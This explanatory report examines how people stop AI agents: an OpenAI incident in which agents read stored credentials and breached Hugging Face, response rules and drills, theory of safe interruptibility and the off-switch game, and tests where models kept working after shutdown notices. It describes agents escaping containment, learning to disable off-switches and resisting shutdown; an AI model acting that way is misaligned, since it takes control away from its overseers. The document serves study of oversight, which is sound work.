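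Staff began stopping the runs more than five and a half hours after the alert on 19 July. In that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's monitoring tool. Containment took another ten days. OpenAI had reported the model family shut down by 23 July, but six days later staff found a little-used version that a check of only the busiest machines would have missed.

Understanding what the agents had done was difficult even without an emergency. Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI and more than a thousand very long transcripts, far too many to read in that time, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents they describe as often unreliable. A person who must decide within minutes whether to stop a system will probably depend on an AI summary too, and mistakes in it could affect the decision.

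### The 30-minute rule and the pauses

OpenAI adopted its 30-minute rule after the incident. The rule applies when the company's monitor detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary and pages the safety, security and research teams. Responders pause the activity unless they can rule out the violation within 30 minutes. They no longer have to decide, as they did in June, whether real but apparently contained activity is serious enough to justify a stop.

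The rule helps only if the monitor raises the alarm. OpenAI says its current system would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, but this comes from the company's own test of a known incident. The monitor relies partly on the chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes out before acting. Fortune (2026) notes that this reasoning does not always reflect a model's real goals. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, told Fortune that the company was aware of the risk and had designed its training to reduce it.

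Half an hour can also be too long. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring detects a concern, so an hour may pass before anyone has to pause the activity. On 11 July, agents took 26 minutes to go from first reading Hugging Face's internal settings to posting live credentials on their message board. An early warning therefore helps more than a quick decision after the attack has begun.

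OpenAI's leaders have since stopped work on a larger scale. In August they announced that they had paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models intended for release. They held back their largest planned reinforcement learning run for longer and restarted it on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). The company says its stronger security requirements caused great cost and delays to its research.

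OpenAI paused work again in September. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that the company stopped all other training, evaluation and tool-based use of its most capable models after an agent found a way to question an outside chatbot on 20 September. Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026) reports that OpenAI will resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and expects to pause again.

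These pauses were real and costly uses of the authority to stop. But executives had days to decide, and pausing a training run does not cut off any customers, so the pauses are weak evidence of whether an on-call engineer would halt a profitable service at three in the morning. OpenAI also decides for itself when its safeguards are good enough to resume.

### Whether an automatic stop keeps people in control

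OpenAI says it aims for fully autonomous shutdown for severe issues, which would remove the wait for a person. People can still exercise control by deciding calmly, in advance, which events should trigger a stop. The system then carries out that decision even if nobody answers the page. Nuclear plants have long worked this way. At Salem, the automatic shutdown was supposed to act before the operators, who became the backup when it failed. An automatic stop may be the only kind fast enough to stop agents that can steal credentials in minutes.

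An automatic stop may also weaken human control. It acts on the same alarms as people, so at the rates in the earlier example, 99 out of 100 stops would be unnecessary. Managers would then have a reason to raise the threshold, and the stop might miss the next real emergency. If the automatic stop works well, people also stop practising, as Bainbridge warned, and may assume that nothing is wrong whenever it hasn't triggered.

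Something like this may have happened on 20 September. OpenAI expected the training run to stop automatically, but it did not, which caused confusion about whether it should have. Staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. If the alert was severe enough for the 30-minute rule to apply, they overran the limit by about two hours. The headline of TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) calls this a failed kill switch. The manual stop eventually worked, but people seem to have been slower to use it because there was also an automatic one.

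An automatic stop improves human control if people also keep a separate manual one. People should set the automatic stop's triggers and decide when to restart the system. Responders also need a clear rule that they must stop the system themselves if the automatic stop fails to act when it should. OpenAI is building a similar automatic stop for its evaluations, which would terminate a run if paged staff do not respond within a short period. The case for automation is weaker where halting is itself dangerous, as it can be for a moving car, because a false alarm could then cause harm.

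The person who decides on a restart needs to be able to judge it. For Astra, its most capable model, OpenAI has deployed monitors that automatically stop potentially unauthorised activity. A task that reaches the model through other software stops, but someone using ChatGPT or the company's coding tool may be asked to review the action before continuing. That reviewer is the customer, who has the authority and time to decide but wants the task finished and may not understand enough to recognise an attack.

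### Knight Capital: a response that spread the fault

Knight Capital, an American trading firm, had very little time to react when its automated order system malfunctioned on 1 August 2012. While processing 212 customer orders, the system made some four million trades in about 45 minutes. The firm lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million a minute. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) described the events in its 2013 order against the firm.

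Knight had stopped using an old function called Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. New software reused the marker that had once activated it. Before the launch, a technician missed one of the eight servers when installing the new software, and nobody checked the work. When customer orders with the marker reached that server, they activated Power Peg. An earlier change had disconnected the code that signaled when an order was complete, so Power Peg kept sending orders.

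Knight's system began emailing staff about an error with Power Peg almost an hour and a half before the market opened. It sent 97 of these emails, but Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. Once trading began, the technology team tried to find the fault while the system kept sending orders. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new software from the seven servers where it worked correctly. The old code was still on those servers, so incoming orders now activated it there too.

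The team tried to roll back the software when they needed to stop trading. Disconnecting the order system from the exchanges would have prevented new trades whatever the cause, and they could have looked for the fault afterwards. The SEC found that Knight had no supervisory procedures to guide staff during such an incident. Even a short drill would probably have led staff to consider whether to stop trading before diagnosing the fault, though the SEC did not find that a drill would have prevented the loss.

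### Drills

A technical test checks the mechanism, and its interval depends mainly on how often faults arise there. In a drill, the responsible people carry out the stop or the fallback, which also tests whether they recognise the problem and know what to do.

| Drill | What people do | What it can reveal | What it leaves uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tabletop | Talk through an invented emergency | Two managers each think the other may order the stop | Whether the controls work, and how long people take |
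| Functional | Perform their tasks on a copy of the system, or with the final command disconnected | The person on duty has no login or cannot follow the instructions | Whether the real system would stop |
| Live | Stop the real system, or part of it, at an agreed time | A forgotten agent keeps running | Whether people would respond without warning |
| Unannounced | Respond to a functional or live drill they did not expect | Nobody answers the page at night | How people would cope with an emergency unlike the one in the drill |

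A tabletop exercise is easy enough to repeat whenever the staff or the system changes. Unannounced drills are the best check on readiness, but staff may mistake a real emergency for another drill, so the company needs an agreed way to confirm which it is. An unannounced live stop can also do real damage, so it makes sense to begin with a single agent.

Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* proposes a stand-down drill before an organisation gives agents access to its systems. The organisation orders an agent to stop, then checks that the agent has stopped all activity and can no longer reach any system. The article argues that the drill must include agents working as a team, because testing them one at a time would have missed what OpenAI's agents did together.

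*Broadband's AI Safety Test Must Start With a Failed Stop Command*, an opinion article by the behavioural scientist Tsipursky, describes a more detailed drill. An authorised employee gives a test agent several harmless simulated changes, including a queued supplier notification and a queued account update, then withdraws permission halfway through. The drill succeeds only if the queued actions stop, the credentials no longer work, any delegated tasks end, and the logs record what happened. Someone must verify all of this independently. If the drill fails, the organisation repairs the fault before giving the agent more permissions.

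These criteria mostly test the mechanism for stopping the agent. An agent could pass with an expert choosing when to stop it, and the company would still know little about whether its ordinary staff could stop it. A drill for staff should start with a sign of trouble and leave them to notice it.

The payment company could plant a forged supplier account in a copy of its system on an ordinary afternoon, without telling the clerk on duty. To pass, the clerk would have to recognise the problem, order the stop without asking permission, reach the right person at the bank and confirm that the records agent had stopped too. The company would time each step and require the clerk to finish before the harm could happen, which for the queued payment means before five o'clock. It should also repeat the drill with the clerk's deputy, and have staff process payments by hand for a morning to see whether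 they still can.

### Whether drills improve real responses

The best evidence comes from medicine, where emergencies are rare for each team but common enough across many hospitals to be counted. Draycott, Crofts and colleagues (2008) studied a hospital in Bristol that trained its maternity staff to handle births in which the baby's shoulder gets stuck. The share of babies injured in such births fell from 9.3 per cent before the training to 2.3 per cent afterwards. Because the study compared one hospital with itself over time, other improvements may have contributed.

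A larger randomised trial (Fransen, van de Ven and colleagues, 2017) had more mixed results. It assigned 24 Dutch maternity units to either a day of simulated emergencies or no extra training. Overall complication rates were the same in both groups, but injuries from babies' shoulders getting stuck during birth were about half as common in the trained units. Rehearsal seems to help most with a specific emergency that has a known procedure. A rehearsed order to cut an agent's access fits that description better than general AI safety training does.

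How often people practise also matters. Anderson, Sebaldt and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned hospital staff to practise resuscitation at different intervals. After a year, 58 per cent of those who practised monthly performed it excellently on a manikin, compared with 15 per cent of those who practised once a year. The trial did not measure patient survival. The best interval for an AI shutdown drill may be different, because the procedure changes whenever the system does.

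There appears to be no published study of whether drills improve the response to a real AI incident. OpenAI staff began stopping the runs more than five and a half hours after the alert in the July incident, and stopped a run about two and a half hours after a reviewer's acknowledgement in the September one. These times are not directly comparable because they are measured from different starting points. Even a fair comparison could not isolate the effect of practice, because OpenAI had also changed its monitoring, rules and security between the two incidents.

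## Whether interruption teaches an AI system to avoid its off-switch

Drills keep staff in practice, but they also interrupt the AI system, which may respond in ways that make later stops harder. If people keep interrupting one kind of work, and interrupted work earns no reward in training, the system may learn to avoid that work or to prevent the interruption. Even a system that has never been stopped may make stops harder through planning, if it infers that it won't finish its task once someone switches it off. Neither response requires fear or a wish to live. When researchers say that a system prefers to stay on, they mean only that it tends to choose actions that keep it running.

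### A robot that learns to stay indoors

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a hypothetical warehouse robot that uses reinforcement learning, so it shifts towards whatever brings more reward. It gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting a box indoors and 1 for carrying in a box from outside, which matters more to its owner. But it rains half the time, and then a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, so it gets no reward. This lowers the average reward for outdoor work to 0.5, less than for sorting, and the robot learns to stay indoors. The owner's priorities haven't changed, and the person only wanted to get the robot out of the rain, but the learning program processes the interruptions as part of the task.

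Drills can have the same effect. Suppose the payment company is training an agent that chooses between task A, with a reward of 1.0, and task B, with a reward of 0.7. An interrupted run earns no reward, so if staff interrupt a share q of the runs of task A, its average reward is 1 − q. Once q exceeds 0.3, the agent earns more reward from B. If real emergencies interrupt 2 per cent of the runs, A's average reward is still 0.98. If the company also holds a drill in every third run, that average falls to about 0.65 and the agent switches to B, even though emergencies are no more common.

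The company could prevent this switch to task B by running interruption drills equally often on both tasks. With a third of all runs interrupted, A would yield an average reward of 0.67 and B 0.47, so the agent would still choose A. But it would also gain from disabling the stop. If doing so reduced its reward by 0.1, the agent would still get more reward on average whenever staff interrupted more than a tenth of its runs of task A.

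*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) tested whether learning programs would learn to avoid being interrupted. The agent crosses a small grid to reach a goal worth 50 points and loses a point for every step. On the shortest route, it has a 50 per cent chance of being halted in a corridor, where it keeps losing points until the run ends. A button on a longer route disables the interruption. After a million training steps each, a program called A2C had learned to press the button, while another called Rainbow ignored it and took the short route, because it learns from interruptions differently.

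### Keeping interruptions out of what the agent learns

Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if it eventually chooses actions as though nobody would interrupt it again, however often people have interrupted it before. Such an agent should neither avoid nor seek interruptions.

They achieve this partly by changing how the interruption enters the training record. The stop mechanism briefly takes over the agent's choice of action, for example by making it stand still. The record then looks as though the agent itself decided to stop, and the lost reward counts against stopping and not against the task. Formally, the agent chooses an action a with probability

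θI × π_int(a) + (1 − θI) × π(a)

Here π is the agent's own policy, its rule for choosing actions, and π_int is the policy that the interruption imposes. I ranges from 0 (the button has not been pressed) to 1 (it has), and θ is the chance that a press takes effect. The agent is safely interruptible if π, applied in the situations the interrupted agent reaches, eventually earns as much reward as the best policy would in a world without interruptions.

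Whether an agent meets this definition depends on how it learns. Split task A into two steps: the agent starts the task, then either finishes it for a reward of 1.0 or has to stop for nothing. Q-learning, a common method, values a step at

reward + γ × (value of the best next action)

where γ discounts later rewards and can be set to 1 here. The best action after starting A is to finish it, so starting A remains worth 1.0 however often staff force a stop. Sarsa, a related method, uses the value of the action that actually came next. If staff stop 40 per cent of runs, Sarsa values starting A at 0.6, and the agent moves to B.

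Orseau and Armstrong repair Sarsa with a small change. After an interruption, the calculation replaces the forced action with one drawn from the agent's own policy, which here would be to finish. Starting A is then worth 1.0 again. In *Interruptibility*, Yudkowsky (2017) describes the repair more simply, saying that after an interruption the program updates itself as if the agent had received the reward it expected.

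Q-learning has no such protection if the record is wrong. If the record shows that the agent tried to finish task A and earned nothing, Q-learning will also lower its estimate of A. Leike and colleagues had to alter Rainbow, a form of Q-learning, to learn from the move the interruption forced instead of the one the agent proposed. A company that trains on its own logs therefore has to check what they contain after a stop, as well as knowing which algorithm it uses.

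### A stop that sometimes has to fail

The proof also requires the chance θ that an interruption takes effect to start below 1 and rise towards it, so some presses of the button must do nothing while the agent is learning. If someone always stopped the agent at the same point, it would never learn what happens after that point.

One schedule that meets the proof's conditions lets a press of the button fail with probability c/log t at step t, where c is a constant of at most 1. With c at 1 and natural logarithms, about 7 per cent of presses would still fail after a million steps, and about 5 per cent after a billion. Setting c to 0.1 cuts these failure rates to a tenth but also slows the agent's exploration of what lies beyond the interruption. Each step is an independent draw, so holding the button down for two steps would reduce a 7 per cent failure rate to about half a per cent. Orseau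 and Armstrong leave open whether the failure rate could fall faster over time.

An emergency stop designed to fail 7 per cent of the time would reach only the lowest level of the functional safety standard. A developer could confine the unreliable button to a simulator, where an ignored press does no harm, and use an enforced stop everywhere else. But the developer would still have to decide how training should treat the runs that the enforced stop ends. Orseau and Armstrong warn that deleting those runs is also likely to introduce a bias.

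For example, suppose a risky task gives a reward of 1.0 half the time and nothing otherwise, for an average of 0.5. Staff notice four out of five failing runs and stop them. If the company deletes those runs, most of the failures are missing from the record the agent learns from. The remaining runs average 0.83, so the agent will choose the risky task over a dependable one with a reward of 0.7.

The guarantee also applies only in the long run, and it assumes that the agent keeps trying every action in every situation and can always get back to where it was. An agent that deletes a company's only copy of a database cannot undo the deletion. Orseau and Armstrong prove a weaker result for an idealised agent that learns to act well in any deterministic world a computer could simulate, though no computer could run the agent itself. They offer it as a counterexample to the claim that a superintelligent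 agent must resist being shut down. The result shows that an agent can in principle be both highly capable and safely interruptible, but it does not show that any real system is.

An agent that behaves as though nobody will ever interrupt it has no reason to save its work before a scheduled stop, such as one at 2 a.m. every night. Orseau and Armstrong suggest that scheduled stops may need a completely different solution, because people want the agent to prepare for them without resisting them. Crash-only design reduces the need to prepare, since the agent already records every step.

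Indifference to the off-switch also doesn't make an agent trustworthy in other ways. In another of Leike and colleagues' grids, agents lost 30 points for taking a shortcut, but only when a supervisor was present. Rainbow, which had ignored the off-switch, took the shortcut whenever the supervisor was absent.

### What is known about language models

Developers usually apply reinforcement learning to language models through policy-gradient methods, which make the model more likely to repeat what it did in well-rewarded runs. A2C, the program that learned to press the button, uses such a method. Leike and colleagues note that these methods are not safely interruptible without modification, though a simple change sometimes makes them so. Orseau and Armstrong were unsure whether every such method could easily be made safely interruptible. The theory therefore gives no assurance that current language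 models are safely interruptible.

The available evidence is indirect. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) summarises a 2023 study in which Ethan Perez and colleagues gave questionnaires to language models. Models with more reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers people rate highly, expressed a stronger preference for avoiding shutdown. But the questionnaires measured stated preferences rather than behaviour, and the training did not penalise interrupted answers. A direct test would train two copies of a model on the same tasks, interrupt only one, and compare how often each later interferes with attempts to stop it. Nobody seems to have published such a test.

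Avoidance can also arise from a reward unrelated to stopping. Conitzer, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, cites a study in which game-playing agents earned rewards for reaching unfamiliar situations. Death only sent them back to the start of the game, but they learned to avoid it because the start had become too familiar.

A deployed model learns nothing from a drill through reinforcement learning if its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, stay fixed. The risk comes when the developer trains the next version on logs from that drill. A training task that rewards only finished work has a similar effect, because a run that hits its time limit gets no reward, like an interrupted run of task A. Developers can reduce the risk by marking stopped runs and checking that the stop itself counts neither for nor against the model. An agent can also keep notes from one run to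 the next. If it reads that its last three supplier payments ended early, it may act differently the next day without further training.

### Planning around a stop

An agent that can plan may avoid being stopped even if nobody has ever interrupted it. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) quotes Stuart Russell's example of a machine that fetches coffee. The machine will fail if someone switches it off on the way, so disabling the off-switch helps it succeed. The same reasoning applies to curing cancer or almost any other task. Researchers call this instrumental convergence, because very different goals make the same intermediate steps useful.

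In *Corrigibility* (2015), Nate Soares and colleagues described an agent without this problem. According to Thorstad's summary of their conditions in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), a corrigible agent tolerates or helps its programmers' attempts to correct it or turn it off, and does not deceive them. It also tends to repair broken safety measures, and it preserves the programmers' ability to shut it down as it changes. The last two conditions matter most for reliability over time, because an agent that met them would help to find latent faults.

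In *The Shutdown Problem* (2025), the philosopher Elliott Thornley says an agent should shut down when someone presses the shutdown button, neither prevent nor cause the press, and otherwise pursue its goals competently. Thorstad reconstructs Thornley's proof that these requirements are hard to combine. The agent could leave the button alone, but given a few conditions on how it chooses, it will make a press less likely if it prefers what it expects to happen without one, and more likely if it prefers what it expects to happen after one.

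For instance, suppose an agent values finishing its task at 10 and being stopped at 0. If there is a 30 per cent chance that the button will be pressed, the agent's expected value is 7. Cutting that chance to 10 per cent would raise the expected value to 9, so the agent would give up anything worth less than 2 to do so. Perez, the law professor, notes a trade-off in Thornley's results. Patience and the ability to tell good options from bad ones make an agent more useful, but can also strengthen its incentive to interfere with the button.

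Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, reach a similar conclusion about agents in situations that their training did not cover. They take a set of rewards under which shutting down is best, and swap the reward for being shut down with the reward for another state that the agent can keep returning to. A sufficiently patient agent will then prefer to stay on. With ten such states, every set of rewards that favours shutdown has ten counterparts that favour staying on. If training makes all of these equally likely, the agent will choose shutdown at most one time in eleven.

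Thorstad, also a philosopher, objects that training does not make them equally likely. A model that has learned not to pay forged invoices in pounds will probably not pay them in euros either, although nobody trained it on euros. Similarly, it may apply what it has learned about obeying a stop to situations it was not trained on. He also objects to the step from "staying on helps with this goal" to "this agent will try to stay on", because an agent can have several goals, and one may be to respect what people want.

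Thorstad's reply to Thornley depends on what happens when somebody asks the agent to stop. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat what it finds on a walk but drops it when told to. A request to stop can change an agent's choice because it is evidence that carrying on would be harmful, and because an agent that cares about people's wishes has a reason not to defy them. Thornley's proof assumes that the agent cares only about outcomes, not about whether it interfered with the button. Thorstad thinks an agent that respects people's wishes would not fit that assumption once asked to stop.

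Thorstad is discussing requests meant to prevent an existential catastrophe, when people would give their reasons emphatically. Routine drills have no such reason behind them, and frequent ones make a stop order weaker evidence of danger. Suppose an agent estimates a 1 per cent chance that its current task is harmful. Staff stop 90 per cent of harmful runs and, by mistake, one harmless run in a thousand. After a stop order, the agent should raise its estimate to 90 per cent. If staff also hold unannounced drills on one run in a hundred, the estimate should be 45 per cent, and with drills on one run in ten, 8 per cent.

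The company could label its drills so that they don't weaken real orders, but then a successful drill would not show that the agent obeys real ones. Drills do not weaken Thorstad's other reason to obey, respect for people's wishes, because an order expresses those wishes even when it is unexplained. Repeated drills will probably make an agent less dependable if it stops only when convinced of danger, but not necessarily if it stops because somebody with authority asked.

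### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Russell and colleagues, 2016) uses a mathematical model to show when an agent gains from letting a person overrule it. In the model, a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or wait and let a person decide. The robot's goal is to do what the person wants, but it is uncertain what that is.

Suppose a robot can take an action that is worth +10 to a person with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise. The expected value is 6 − 4 = 2 if the robot acts and 0 if it switches itself off. If it waits for the person to decide, and the person never makes a mistake, only good actions go ahead and the expected value is 6. A person who decides wrongly in a fraction e of cases blocks some good actions and allows some bad ones, which lowers the expected value of waiting to 6 − 10e. Waiting is then better than acting only if e is below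 0.4.

Suppose a robot puts probability p on the action being good, where p is at least one half. Waiting for the person to decide is better only if the person's error rate, e, is less than 1 − p, the probability the robot gives to being wrong itself. A robot that is 99 per cent sure gains from waiting only if the person errs less than 1 per cent of the time.

| How sure the robot is that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting, no errors | Value of waiting, 5% errors | Value of waiting, 20% errors |
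|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 5.5 | 4 |
| 80% | 6 | 8 | 7.5 | 6 |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 8.5 | 7 |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 9.4 | 7.9 |

A robot that is 90 per cent sure its action is right should wait for an overseer who errs 5 per cent of the time. If lack of practice raises that error rate to 20 per cent, the robot does better by acting without permission. The loss of skill therefore makes the overseer worse at using the off-switch and weakens the robot's incentive to leave it in place.

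As the robot watches more human decisions, it should also become surer of what people want, so less human error is enough to remove its incentive to defer. The probability in the model is the robot's own estimate, so unjustified confidence weakens the incentive just as much as real knowledge. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) points out the opposite danger, that a robot that is too uncertain keeps deferring and is too inefficient to be useful.

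A robot has a reason to bypass an overseer who blocks good actions, but not one who approves everything, because with the latter it gets the same result by waiting as by acting. Even if the overseer stops every bad action, a robot that is 99 per cent sure its action is good will do better by acting alone once the overseer blocks more than about 1 per cent of good actions. A drill that destroys the value of the work it interrupts counts as such a block, so drills on one run in 50 would be too many. Drills that let the robot resume its work destroy far less of that value.

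A robot that cared about everything its overseers value would also value the drill, since it keeps the off-switch working. The basic model leaves this out because it covers a single decision and nothing after it. Another limit, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge, is that the person's decision is the robot's only source of information about what it should do. If the robot could learn this another way, it might disable its off-switch, gather the information, and then decide whether to act.

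*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) drops the assumption that the person sees everything relevant. An AI can still always defer to a perfectly rational person who is fully informed. But when each side sees only part of the situation, the AI can have new reasons to disable the switch, and simple measures meant to encourage deference may backfire. An engineer who sees only a summary of an agent's actions, for example, has only a partial view.

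These models describe an ideal agent that calculates what is best for its overseer. No current language model is known to choose this way, so the thresholds show the direction of an incentive but do not predict behaviour.

### Compensating the agent for being stopped

A large penalty for disobeying a stop command may not outweigh an agent's incentive to resist. If the penalty is 1,000 points, an agent that expects to gain 2,000 from carrying on will still disobey. Perez reports a proof by Alessio Benavoli and colleagues that no penalty on an ordinary scale can make disobedience always impermissible, because the penalty would have to be infinitely larger than any reward. They propose that the agent consider the stop command first and compare rewards only among the options that obey it. This works only if the surrounding system can then reach a safe state.

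Another approach is to make the agent indifferent to being stopped, so that a stop neither lowers nor raises its reward. In 2015, Armstrong proposed giving an agent reward to make up for an interruption. In the two-task example, the agent would still receive 1.0 for an interrupted run of task A, so it would have no reason to switch to B. Soares and colleagues used the same idea to make agents indifferent to a future change in their goals.

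An error in the compensation hardly matters in a single stop, but frequent drills turn it into a steady incentive to avoid or provoke interruptions. If compensation is only 0.6, the agent loses 0.4 with each interruption, and it abandons task A once staff interrupt more than three-quarters of its runs. If it loses only 0.1 by disabling the stop, it gains from doing so once they interrupt more than a quarter. If compensation is 1.2, the agent gains 0.2 from each interruption and learns to provoke them.

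Perfect compensation leaves an agent with nothing to gain or lose from the button, so the agent has no reason to keep it working. It would not deliberately disconnect the button, but if a software update did, the agent would have no reason to report the fault. Indifference therefore falls short of corrigibility, and staff still need proof tests.

### Training for neutrality about when shutdown comes

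Thornley's own remedy, proposed in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025), is to train agents that have no preference about how long they run. They would have preferences only between courses of events of the same length. Such an agent would prefer paying ten invoices correctly in an hour to paying five in an hour, but it would have no preference between either result and any result of a two-hour run.

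Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) argue in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* that an agent with no preference between a short run and a long one will not spend resources to make the long one more likely. To train agents to lack this preference, they reduce the reward when an agent keeps choosing the same length, which pushes it to vary its choice. They then score the agent on neutrality and usefulness. Neutrality is highest when the agent chooses all available lengths equally often. With two lengths, an even split scores 1 and a 90 to 10 split scores 0.47. Usefulness measures how well the agent does compared with the best possible result for the length it chose.

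The group updated its latest results on 7 October 2026, in *Towards shutdownable agents generalizing stochastic choice*. On grids they had not seen in training, the agents were 11 or 17 per cent more useful than ordinary agents, depending on the learning method. The group also trained four language models of between 8 and 20 billion parameters, and reports that they remained neutral and useful in new contexts. It had found that some of its earlier results with language models were partly due to the order of the options, so it repeated those experiments with larger models, put the options in random order, and let the models reason before answering.

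An earlier version of the paper by Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) included a harder test, in which models could give something up to influence when shutdown came. Training cut the average probability that they would do so from 0.62 to 0.30 in one model and from 0.42 to 0.23 in another. The group has since replaced these models, and the order of the options may have affected the results. Even if the figures are accurate, training reduced the models' tendency to influence shutdown but did not eliminate it.

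Thorstad's main objection is that neutral agents perform worse. Suppose an agent can collect one coin in a short run, or two by pressing a button that extends the run. An ordinary agent extends the run and collects two, while a neutral one picks each length half the time and averages 1.5. If the longer run offered 100 coins, the neutral agent would average about 50. The usefulness score does not reflect this loss, because it compares the agent only with others that ran for the same time. The 11 and 17 per cent gains are therefore not evidence against the objection.

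How much this matters depends on who decides how long the agent runs. The payment company sets the hours itself, so it loses little if the agent has no preference about them. A robot that has to recharge its own battery is a harder case, because it must keep itself running to do its work.

Neutrality should withstand repeated drills better than compensation does, because it does not depend on setting the right amount for each stop. Later training is a greater threat than drills, since the preference for staying on may return if a developer trains a neutral model further on tasks that reward longer runs. The developer would therefore have to test neutrality again after every update. A neutral agent may also weaken the stop by accident, for instance by moving its work to a faster server that the shutdown controller cannot reach. Neutrality gives it no reason to avoid such a move.

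### A system that wants to be switched off

Conitzer proposes reversing the incentive by making shutdown the AI system's primary goal, an idea he credits partly to earlier work by others. The system could not easily reach its off-switch, so it would do useful work only as its second choice.

He imagines two sandboxes (closed computing environments), one inside the other. The system works in the inner one, and a button that shuts it down sits just outside. Developers make the outer sandbox as strong as they can but deliberately make the inner one weak, so that a system with any worrying ability can get out quickly. For example, they could set up a web page that shuts the system down when it visits. If the system ever gained unrestricted internet access, it would go to that page and switch itself off. The system therefore keeps working inside while it is weak but shuts itself down if it becomes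 dangerously capable, even if nobody has noticed the danger.

The obvious objection is that a system that aims to be shut down may behave alarmingly so that people will shut it down. Conitzer himself notes that it might go further and destroy far more than itself, create other AI systems to make sure that it stays off, or gather power first so that its plan cannot fail. He suggests instructing it to shut down quickly and with little effect on the world, but concedes that this is hard to specify precisely. An instruction is also only one influence on a language model, so a model trained to complete every task it receives might delay its own shutdown until it had finished.

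The scheme also relies on people behaving well after it succeeds. Conitzer sketches a proof that developers would never build a dangerous system this way, given four assumptions: they have anticipated every dangerous ability, they try systems of gradually increasing capability, a system that can escape presses the button immediately, and the developers then stop building stronger ones. Perez objects that no engineer can guarantee the last assumption.

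Commercial pressure would work against this safeguard every time the system switched itself off, because the developers could easily restore their product by strengthening the inner sandbox. Conitzer warns that restarting the system immediately with a harder escape would make the original safeguard pointless. He also describes the opposite problem, in which the system fails to escape for years, people come to depend on it, and then it finds the way out. An earlier model might not work as a fallback, because if a newly published discovery made the escape possible, the earlier model might use it too.

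Regular drills suit this design badly. Each drill fulfills the system's goal of being shut down, so if the system is still learning, training will reinforce whatever it was doing just before. It will learn to seek interruptions, and safe interruptibility rules out both seeking and avoiding them. Each drill also ends with a restart. A system whose goal is to stay off would then have a reason to prevent the next restart, perhaps by deleting the saved copies staff would use to restore it.

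## What shutdown tests on current models show

Theory can explain why an AI system might gain from avoiding shutdown, but finding out how often real models ignore an order to stop requires tests. Researchers interrupt models mid-task and count how often they carry on. The results apply mainly to requested stops, and to enforced stops that the agent has enough access to alter.

### What counts as resistance

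Shutdown resistance is behaviour by an AI system that prevents, delays or undermines an authorised shutdown. A test records only the behaviour, which can have several causes. Suppose the payment company tells its agent to stop, and the agent sends another payment instead. The agent may have misread the message, for example as a deadline. It may have understood the order but doubted that it came from the company. It may have tried to stop but used a format that the surrounding program did not recognise. Or it may have accepted the order but put off stopping until it had finished the invoice.

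An agent that finishes the invoice is resisting shutdown, even if its reason is helpful, because the company ordered an immediate stop. An agent that misreads the message or sends a malformed reply is not resisting. Doubt about the sender is harder to classify, since an attacker can easily switch off an agent that obeys anyone who claims authority. The agent keeps running in all four cases, but the company needs to know why to decide whether to fix the wording, the program or the model.

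Researchers and operators may count the same reply differently. In one part of the *ShutdownMod* experiments, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) discarded 2.4 per cent of replies because the model had named a permitted response to a stop order but left out a required field. Discarding these replies makes sense when measuring resistance, but in an emergency an operator would have to treat them as failed stops.

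### An unfinished task and an unclear order

The best-known test comes from Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems. It reported results in 2025, and Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish published a journal version in 2026. Thorstad considers it the most comprehensive assessment so far and describes its design. The researchers gave 13 models a list of maths problems, and each model had to run a command to get the next problem. Partway through, the model was told that the next use of the command would shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting only if it answered later problems, so failed attempts to avoid shutdown did not count.

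OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. With an added instruction to comply with shutdown, the rate fell to 2 per cent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67 per cent of runs when it was told to comply even if this interrupted its task. Its rate fell to 2 per cent only when it was told that the instruction took priority over "literally any other instruction".

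The rates depend so much on wording that it is unclear what they measure. The models may have had conflicting instructions, to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, and misjudged which took priority. The setting was also artificial, and a model may have treated a sudden shutdown notice in the middle of some maths problems as a puzzle to solve or a cue to play the rogue AI of science fiction. But confusion explains Grok 4's behaviour less well, because it usually carried on after researchers had told it to accept the interruption.

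A team at Google DeepMind ran experiments that help to separate these explanations. It told three leading models that shutdown took priority and that they could comply by continuing to ask for the next problem. Thorstad reports that resistance disappeared. It stayed at zero when the team told the models that they would be wiped and replaced by a more capable system, although a model that was trying to survive should have resisted more. The team also sent the shutdown order after the last problem, when the models had nothing left to finish, and the models always complied.

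An unfinished task and unclear instructions therefore explain these results better than a drive to survive does. The title of Schlatter and colleagues' paper, *Incomplete tasks induce shutdown resistance in some frontier LLMs*, also names the unfinished task as a cause. There is still dispute over how worrying the finding is.

Thorstad accepts that some models resist shutdown in some situations, but he does not think this shows that future models would resist when continuing could cause a catastrophe. Nothing in the test was harmful, so the models had no reason to stop other than the order itself. This was a single study of one task, and when the instructions were clear, one of the 13 models accounted for most of the resistance.

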